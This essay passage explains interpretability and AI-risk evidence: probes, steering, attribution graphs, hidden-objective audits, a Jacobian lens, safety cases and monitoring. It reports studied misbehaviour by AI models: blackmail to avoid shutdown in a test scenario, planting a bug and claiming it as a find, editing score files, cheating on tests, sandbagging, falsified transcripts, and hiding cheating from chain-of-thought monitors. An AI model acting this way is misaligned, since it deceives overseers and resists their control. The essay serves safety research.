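Here h is the recorded activity, w is a list of weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for capability. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as in the example with cats and tax. Finally, the researchers test the probe on requests it wasn't trained on, preferably of a different kind.

Probes take little compute and work surprisingly well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes were better than a more elaborate tool at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research there, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

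But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) makes this point and adds that each probe measures a single concept that a researcher chose. An accurate probe for harmful requests can flag them even if the model ignores the information, but it can't explain why the model refuses some of them or reveal a hidden goal that nobody thought to look for.

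### Changing the activity

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change the activity and see what happens to the output. If v is a direction of length 1, they can remove it from the activity h or add more of it:

removing: h′ = h − (h · v)v

steering: h′ = h + s × v

The number s sets the strength. One way to find a direction for honesty is to record the model's activity for pairs of honest and dishonest answers and average the differences between them.

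Lindsey and colleagues used this approach to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers replaced the activity that represented Texas with the activity for California, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". That would be very hard to explain if it had only memorised the direct link, although the researchers found that this link existed as well.

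A swap like this is better evidence of what part of a model does than a removal that only causes a failure. Removing a fuse from a radio stops the music, even though the fuse doesn't pick up the station. The Texas experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers could predict the specific new answer.

Interventions can also overstate a direction's influence. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the new activity at six times its natural strength. The result shows what the direction can do at that strength, but it may have less influence in ordinary use.

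### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who wants to train a probe has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find directions without being told. It is a second network that turns a model's activity into a long list of "features", most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from the list. In a common version, training reduces

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity ĥ. The second term penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This automates working out that (−0.5, 0.87) meant tax. Afterwards, people or other models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

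This loss does not require the features to be the ones the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew, and it recovered only 9% of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods did about as well at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations. The more elaborate tool that performed worse than probes at Google DeepMind was a sparse autoencoder, so Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on the method a lower priority.

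These are serious results, but they mostly show that sparse autoencoders are not worth using where a simpler tool can do the same job. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that the method is useful elsewhere. Its most plausible use is helping researchers form hypotheses that nobody had thought of, which a probe can't do.

### Following one answer through a model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

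1. They trained a replacement for the parts of the model that process each token separately. It had 30 million features, many of which people could label.
2. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention and added corrections wherever the replacement's activity differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output.
4. They deleted the weak contributions and grouped related features together.
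5. They changed the matching activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

The last step is necessary because the diagram describes the replacement, which could produce the same output in a different way.

One of the graphs showed planning. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a word they chose at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

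This finding contradicts the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can't look further ahead. But the plan covers only a single line of verse, and the researchers found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they studied. The finding doesn't show whether a model can form a plan that lasts for weeks.

Another graph showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The small network in the study of modular addition used a different method. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match what the graph showed. The model had learned to explain addition from human writing, and this skill is separate from its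 ability to add.

A model's written working can be misleading in the same way. In one example, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine, so it worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. Someone who read only the text might have thought the model had calculated it. But the graph didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

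Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, to test whether other people could discover it. They gave it documents saying that the automatic scorers used in training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy these biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams with different kinds of access tried to find the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

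That is encouraging for auditors, but we can't credit all of it to reading internals, because the same study also used two techniques that need only text. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it continue raw text outside the chat format. These can work because a model that has learned to hide information as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

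Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. A feature for the scorers' biases was active in all 100 short chat prompts, but in one of 100 when they removed the chat format. The biases had apparently become part of how the model represented its role as an assistant. One supposed bias was a liking for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often wrote these verses, though nobody had directly trained it to. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that it would start one from about 48% to about 12%. This is good evidence that the features influenced its behaviour, but weaker evidence that an inspector could have found the objective without help, since the researchers already knew what it was.

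AuditBench offers a fairer comparison of methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, and this training worked better on half of the models than on the rest. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

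| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals, and in each of them another model helps by writing a wide range of prompts. Tools that do use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate. On the models with the more effective training against confessing, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3 or 4 percentage points compared with chat alone.

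Tools that read internals sometimes helped the agent find what it had missed with chat alone. For one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent discovered this opposition in 1 of 16 runs using only chat. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of governments, asked the right questions and succeeded in 8 runs. With an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activity in words, it succeeded in 14. Two of the text-only tools led to 15 successes each.

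Useful readings didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering for honesty did more harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on the false leads.

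A defender of interpretability could reasonably object that a better investigator would learn more from the same readings, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues agree that this may happen as agents improve, but they warn that behaviours implanted by brief training may be easier to find in a model's activity than ones that develop gradually.

### Words that a model doesn't write

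The "Jacobian lens" from Anthropic's paper of July 2026 turns a model's activity into a list of words. It relies on the calculus used in training. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activity h would affect the activity at the last layer, for the current token and for later ones. They average this over a thousand texts to get a matrix J, and use it to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

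J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's last matrix, which normally converts its final activity into token scores, and "norm" is a standard rescaling. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. They often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these contents with the brain activity that people can report and reason with.

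The researchers tried the lens on a blackmail test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to email. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Before it had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as a test.

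The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the model's activity and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

| | Normal activity | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

So recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well. It was probably not the main one, since the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of runs with the intervention, usually because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. The intervention may also have done more than hide the test, because a model that can't represent "fake" might be generally worse at judging what is real. Still, the experiment measured an effect that a purely behavioural test would have missed, since the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of the 180 normal runs.

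In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's earlier study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model as an example of simple steering that worked better than complicated methods. His team had given up trying to understand models completely and now prefers methods that it can check on practical tasks.

Anthropic also applied the lens to transcripts from its pre-release safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" just as the model changed its approach and "fake" when it decided to add the bug, before it had written anything about deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation".

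The word "fake" is hard to interpret by itself. It also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results and correctly treated them as a trick, and a reader can't tell from a list of words who is faking what. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges this limit. It adds that the lens misses concepts with no single-token name and gives some readings that no one can interpret.

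The researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had begun to behave badly more broadly as a result. When they asked it for ordinary code, such as a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answer. The lens showed almost none of these words in a similar model without the bad training, given the same 40 requests. In the model that Marks and colleagues had trained, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was a simple multiplication, but neither word appeared in the normal version.

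These results are promising for screening models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on a model that anyone can download, so outsiders can check how it works. But the researchers knew which words to expect in both models with bad training. They also say that behaviour that has become automatic might not show up in the lens.

### A proof that covers every input

At best, an explanation of a model's mechanism could provide a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) provides such guarantees for a very simple task. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

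The researchers then worked out how the transformers did it. Each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. For the input 10, 12, 12, 13, the number 13 gets about 62% of the attention, the two 12s share 36%, and 10 gets less than 2%, so the output is 13.

Someone who knows this doesn't need to run every input. A proof can establish from the weights that attention rises with the size of the number and that copying works, and then assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as it possibly could. The result is a guaranteed minimum b for the model's average score:

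average of f(input) ≥ b

Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such a proof. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Treat the main parts of the model separately | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

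The second method takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees, and an explanation that merely sounds convincing won't produce a good one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs as a way to judge explanations.

The guarantee covers the average over all inputs, so it doesn't establish that the model gets any particular one right. A minimum of 95.3% would allow nearly 800,000 wrong answers. That might be acceptable for picking the largest number, but a safety guarantee would have to exclude even one disaster. The same kind of theorem could do this in principle, if harmful outputs scored 0, all others scored 1, and the proof showed that the average is exactly 1. That theorem would require a mathematical definition of a harmful output, and nobody has one that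 covers everything a chatbot might produce.

It is also harder to prove guarantees about larger models, because every part of a network does a little that the explanation doesn't cover. If ten parts can each shift a score by up to 1 in either direction, their effects will usually cancel to some extent, and the total might be about 3. But a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with only one layer, compared with dozens in a large language model, and still found that these worst-case totals grow quickly and can make a guarantee worthless.

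### Two correct accounts of one network

More than one explanation can fit a network perfectly. The small network that computed "exclusive or" had the output h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ was the number of 1s in the input and h₂ was 1 only if both inputs were 1. One engineer might say that the network counts the 1s and subtracts two if both inputs are 1. Another might write the same output as (h₁ − h₂) − h₂ and say that the network computes "or" and subtracts "and". Both accounts match the weights and give the right output for every input.

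Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common this is. They trained networks on simple logical rules of the same sort, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several explanations passed the field's usual tests. Different sets of parts could reproduce the same behaviour, different algorithms could fit the same network, and a single algorithm could fit in several places in the network.

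This is a problem for anyone who claims to have found "the" algorithm in a large model. It matters less for safety if the competing accounts agree about every input, as the two engineers do. One machine can have several true descriptions, as Marr's cash register did. The problem is more serious when two accounts agree on every case researchers have examined but differ on one they haven't, as with the model that may recognise danger or just the usual wording of dangerous requests. Researchers then need an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results, and they can design one only if they have thought of both accounts.

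### What a clean inspection is worth

An inspector who finds a hidden goal and shows that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour has strong evidence. Finding nothing is much less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an inspection would find it one time in four and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the probability only from 10% to about 7.7%. If the inspection would find the goal nine times in ten, a clean result would lower the probability to about 1.1%.

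Nobody knows how often examining a current model's internals would detect a real problem. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the idea that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance they had missed one.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda says he doesn't expect current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe. In theory, a model could contain a harmful behaviour that no feasible inspection would find. For example, the behaviour might be triggered only by a secret password that the model can check but that can't feasibly be worked out from its weights.

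Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one safeguard among several. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he also objects to people who dismiss behavioural tests as unreliable and then treat interpretability as the only solution, since neither is very reliable. Someone who rejects internal evidence because it is incomplete would have to rely on behavioural tests, which can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

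Even a correct finding may not persuade anyone. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader doubted that researchers could convince others that an AI was deceptive without behavioural evidence. A company would probably want more than a list of words from a lens before it withdrew a valuable product. The interventions help because they turn a reading into behaviour that people can see, such as 13 attempts at blackmail where there had been none.

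Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the most ambitious defence. He points out that people can find a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, only by trial and error. If they could look inside models, he argues, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model contains. The second aim seems closer than the first, since researchers can already find out a good deal about what a model represents. Blocking every jailbreak would require a guarantee about all possible prompts, and so far the best guarantees of that kind are for transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

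## How behavioural and mechanistic evidence are combined

Medical researchers have long had to combine evidence of what a treatment does with evidence of how it works. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that a causal claim in medicine needs both evidence that the cause makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism that could produce that difference. For the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, the first is the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers, and the second is the damage that chemicals in smoke do to lung cells.

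Behavioural and mechanistic evidence can each make up for a weakness in the other. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but no mechanism leads from carrying a lighter to a tumour, so we look for another explanation and find smoking. Conversely, a drug may have both a useful and a harmful effect in the body. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't.

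The main objection is that a good trial can establish a causal claim by itself. When chance decides who gets a drug, the two groups differ only by luck in everything else, including how many people carry lighters. If far more people recover in the group that got the drug, it almost certainly helped, even if nobody knows how. Russo and Williamson could reply that such a trial is also evidence that some mechanism exists, since the drug must have worked somehow. But showing that a mechanism exists is much less than explaining how it works. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous about which mechanism we need evidence of and how much evidence we need. She supports two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones. A summary on a University of Kent blog says, fairly cautiously, that a causal claim "typically requires" both kinds of evidence.

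### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors suspected that these beats could trigger a fatal rhythm disturbance, and reasoned that suppressing them with a drug should save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea only in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the researchers had already confirmed the first step of the mechanism in them.

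They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The table shows the deaths after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% of the patients on the drugs and 3.5% of those on placebo, a difference that Journal Watch calls highly significant. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they didn't know what else the drugs did to the heart. The researchers couldn't explain the extra deaths when they published these results.

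CAST shows the danger of relying on a plausible mechanism, but it also counts against the stronger versions of Russo and Williamson's thesis, because doctors had an excellent reason to stop prescribing these drugs to such patients before anyone knew how the drugs killed them.

An AI researcher who suppresses a direction linked to deception, like a doctor who suppresses extra heartbeats, has changed something that tends to accompany the harm. The researcher still has to check whether the model deceives people less.

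### Carrying a result over to new conditions

A drug trial provides evidence about people like those who took part. Suppose a drug was safe in a trial of people with healthy livers. A pharmacologist who knows that the liver breaks the drug down can predict that it will build up to a dangerous level in someone with liver disease, although nobody in the trial had liver disease. The trial results alone would give her no basis for predicting whether the drug was safe for that person.

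Knowing the mechanism behind an AI model's behaviour can help researchers predict what it will do in cases they haven't tested. Suppose a model refuses every request in English for help with a weapon. If researchers find that the refusals depend on a direction in the model's activations that responds to the meaning of a request in many languages, they have some reason to expect refusals in Welsh too. If the direction responds only to certain English words, they should expect the model to comply with some requests in Welsh.

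This inference assumes that the mechanism works the same way in Welsh, and the only way to check is to try Welsh requests. But a few dozen might be enough to check a specific prediction, whereas someone with no explanation would have to start testing from scratch.

### A test and an inspection together

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test finds nothing. If m is the chance that the test misses the capability in a model that has it, and the test never raises a false alarm, then

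P(capability | test finds nothing) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

If a test misses the capability 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has it to 3.2%. If the test misses it 80% of the time, perhaps because the model detects the test and underperforms, the probability falls only to 8.2%.

Suppose researchers follow the poor test with a check of the model's internals that misses 20% of real cases and gives false alarms for 10% of harmless models. A clear result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 8.2% to 1.9%. The two imperfect checks together are more reassuring than the better test alone.

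If the check raises an alarm instead, the ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, and the probability rises to about 42%. The alarm is still more likely to be false than true, so it would be hasty to call the model dangerous. But the alarm gives testers a good reason to try harder to bring out that skill, and if they succeed, they will have shown that the model has it.

The calculation assumes that the internal check works as well on models that got past the test as on any others. If the check misses only 20% of all models with the capability, overlap between the two checks makes little difference, because at most 20% of those models could get past both, and the final probability would be 2.4%. The 20% figure itself is a more serious problem. Researchers have to estimate it on models known to have the capability, often ones they trained for the purpose, and these may be easier to catch. If the check misses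 70% of the capable models that get past the test, a clear result leaves the probability at 6.5%.

Behavioural and mechanistic evidence are likely to share some blind spots. A model's internal activity depends on its input, so if a test never brings out a skill, recordings made during that test may show no sign of the skill either. If a developer uses one AI model to write the test, grade the answers and label the internal features, a mistake in that model's judgement can affect all three. The best second check is one that would fail for different reasons from the first, even if it is a little less accurate.

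### What a developer's conclusions rest on

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the main reasons for the conclusions about dangerous capabilities are behavioural.

| Question | Anthropic's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help to develop new chemical or biological weapons? | Not enough to cross the threshold | It did about as well as Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses |
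| Can it replace AI researchers? | Far from it | Internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of research because of AI, and outside tests agreed |
| Can it hack? | At least as well as Mythos 5.1, with no sign of new kinds of attack | Results on Anthropic's own tests |

For known weapons, Anthropic treats the model as having the capability. It had explained this approach in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed the capability threshold, so it applied the matching protections.

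The July card also lists the evidence behind Anthropic's capability assessments: automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people, attempts by outside experts to find weaknesses, and third-party assessments. None of these requires looking inside the model. Analyses of the model's internals come much later, in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to one on possible sandbagging. This suggests that Anthropic uses these analyses mostly to check whether it can trust the results of behavioural tests. That seems sensible, given how often current interpretability methods miss things.

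The most notable recent change in Anthropic's risk assessment came from disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than from tests or inspections. In July, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning tendencies that a model's developers didn't intend, at "very low". On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised this to "low", because the disclosures had left Anthropic less certain.

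How developers get from this evidence to a decision is less clear. thezvi complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model and then decides by overall impression whether it has crossed a threshold, without saying what higher number would have been enough. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he disputes the one about AI research for the later Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. With a threshold near 2, an estimate that uncertain can't establish whether the model has crossed it, so someone has to use judgement.

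### Safety cases

A safety case sets out that judgement so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed.

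The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has this structure. It consists of eight numbered claims, several of them with supporting claims. The third is that severe misalignment which nobody knows about, and which affects the model's behaviour in general, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

1. Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
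2. Experience with training processes that people deliberately designed to cause trouble suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
4. It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

Going from "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely" is the same kind of calculation as in the example of the test and the inspection, but in words. Suppose the starting probability was 10% and each argument had a likelihood ratio of one third. If the four arguments were independent, together they would reduce the probability to about 0.14%. If they all relied on the same underlying evidence, they would count as one argument and reduce it only to 3.6%. The actual reduction is presumably somewhere in between. The first and fourth arguments probably overlap, since much of Anthropic's experience with earlier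 models comes from testing them in similar ways. Both would be weaker if evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among the limitations.

Writing the argument out lets a critic say which claim she rejects, though it doesn't make the argument stronger. It is harder for her to do this when she is given a long list of test scores followed by a conclusion.

OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable. Nobody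 can yet calculate what a model will do after another month of training, whereas an engineer writing a safety case for a reactor can usually calculate what happens when a pump fails.

The guidelines combine technical evidence with rules for the people in charge. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests and stop the run if the rate passes a set limit, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would have made the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case easier to deal with. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The veto is a good rule if the reviewers disagree for different reasons, but it adds little if they all rely on the same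 summary from the training team.

These guidelines cover only training. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release.

### Two checks in one monitor

OpenAI combines internal and behavioural evidence to monitor its models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and send anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any readable reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed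 to run the models it monitors.

An example with invented numbers shows why two stages help. Suppose 100 of 10 million actions are harmful, and the classifiers catch 95% of these but also flag 1% of the harmless ones. They would flag 95 harmful actions and about 100,000 harmless ones, far too many for people to read. If the investigators then recognise 95% of the flagged harmful actions and dismiss 99.9% of the false alarms, about 190 alerts remain, nearly half of them for harmful actions.

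But the system now flags an action only if it looks suspicious at both stages, so it catches about 90% of harmful actions, fewer than the classifiers catch alone. In the earlier calculation, an alarm from either the test or the inspection was enough to cause concern, which lowers the chance of missing something but produces more false alarms. Requiring both checks to agree is reasonable when there are millions of actions to check, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release a model, because losing a few weeks to a false alarm is better than a disaster.

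### The written chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is partly behaviour and partly mechanism. The model produces it as text, which a monitor can read. This text also becomes input to the model as it continues, so it is part of how the model reaches the answer, as in the problem of the five cups.

Researchers can test how much a model relies on its written reasoning by changing a line and seeing whether the answer changes. But the written reasoning can be incomplete. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked through a problem involving a cosine, for example, nothing it wrote showed where its value for the cosine came from. So a written plan to cheat is fairly strong evidence that a model will cheat, while reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weaker evidence that it won't.

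OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Developers can accidentally reduce monitorability by training a model with an automated grader that lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model can then raise its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less, and training may favour either.

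Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs and mentions it in nine out of ten of those. After such training, it might still cheat in 10% of its runs but mention it in only one out of ten of those. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then detect cheating in 1% of runs instead of 9%. CAST exposed this same mistake, in which training suppresses a sign of the problem without fixing it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore recommends that graders not see the chain of thought at all.

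Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has proposed that AI developers agree on capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. It wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That is a sensible place to start, because a developer who can no longer read a model's reasoning has less evidence about whether the model is dangerous or safe, and under a rule like this the missing evidence of safety would be a reason to stop.

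### What outside auditors can establish

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Opus 5 itself. Outside evaluators get some access before release. METR and Frontier Design, for example, tested Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). An outside evaluator's agreement is stronger evidence if the evaluator had enough access to find a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's conclusion is wrong. If auditors see so little that they would approve a wrong conclusion nine times in ten, and they always approve a right one, their approval lowers that chance only to about 9%.

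| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Prove that a model has a skill by getting it to succeed | Whether a failure comes from the model or from filters around it |
| The model without filters, with its full reasoning | Measure its best performance more accurately | Whether it relies on information it doesn't write down |
| Weights and internal activity | Change the activity or retrain the model and see what happens | How the behaviour arose in training |
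| Training records and logs | Check what training rewarded and what went wrong | What the model will do in new situations |

Retraining can be especially useful against sandbagging. Suppose a model scores near zero on a set of hacking tasks, and an auditor trains it briefly on twenty solved examples. If the model then solves most of a large set of different tasks, it probably had the skill already, because twenty examples are very unlikely to have taught it that much. Training also revealed the difference between networks A and B.

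The best tools in AuditBench used only text, so access to a model's internals isn't always the most valuable kind. But some of these tools, such as continuing raw text outside the chat format, need permissions that ordinary customers may not have. A developer could grant these permissions without handing over the weights, which it has good reason to protect from theft. For experiments that do need the weights, auditors could work on the developer's computers.

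Records of a model's training and use can matter as much as the model itself. METR discovered that agents had falsified transcripts at OpenAI because it could read the transcripts. Chatting with the same models would not have revealed this. An auditor who wants to know whether a grader saw a model's reasoning during training also needs the training code or logs, since the finished model may look the same either way.

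OpenAI's proposal for capability limits depends on this kind of access. It would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but that the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. To check the figures, an auditor would have to run the model on text the company hadn't chosen and see the probability it gave to each token. The auditor wouldn't need the weights, but an ordinary chat window doesn't show those probabilities.
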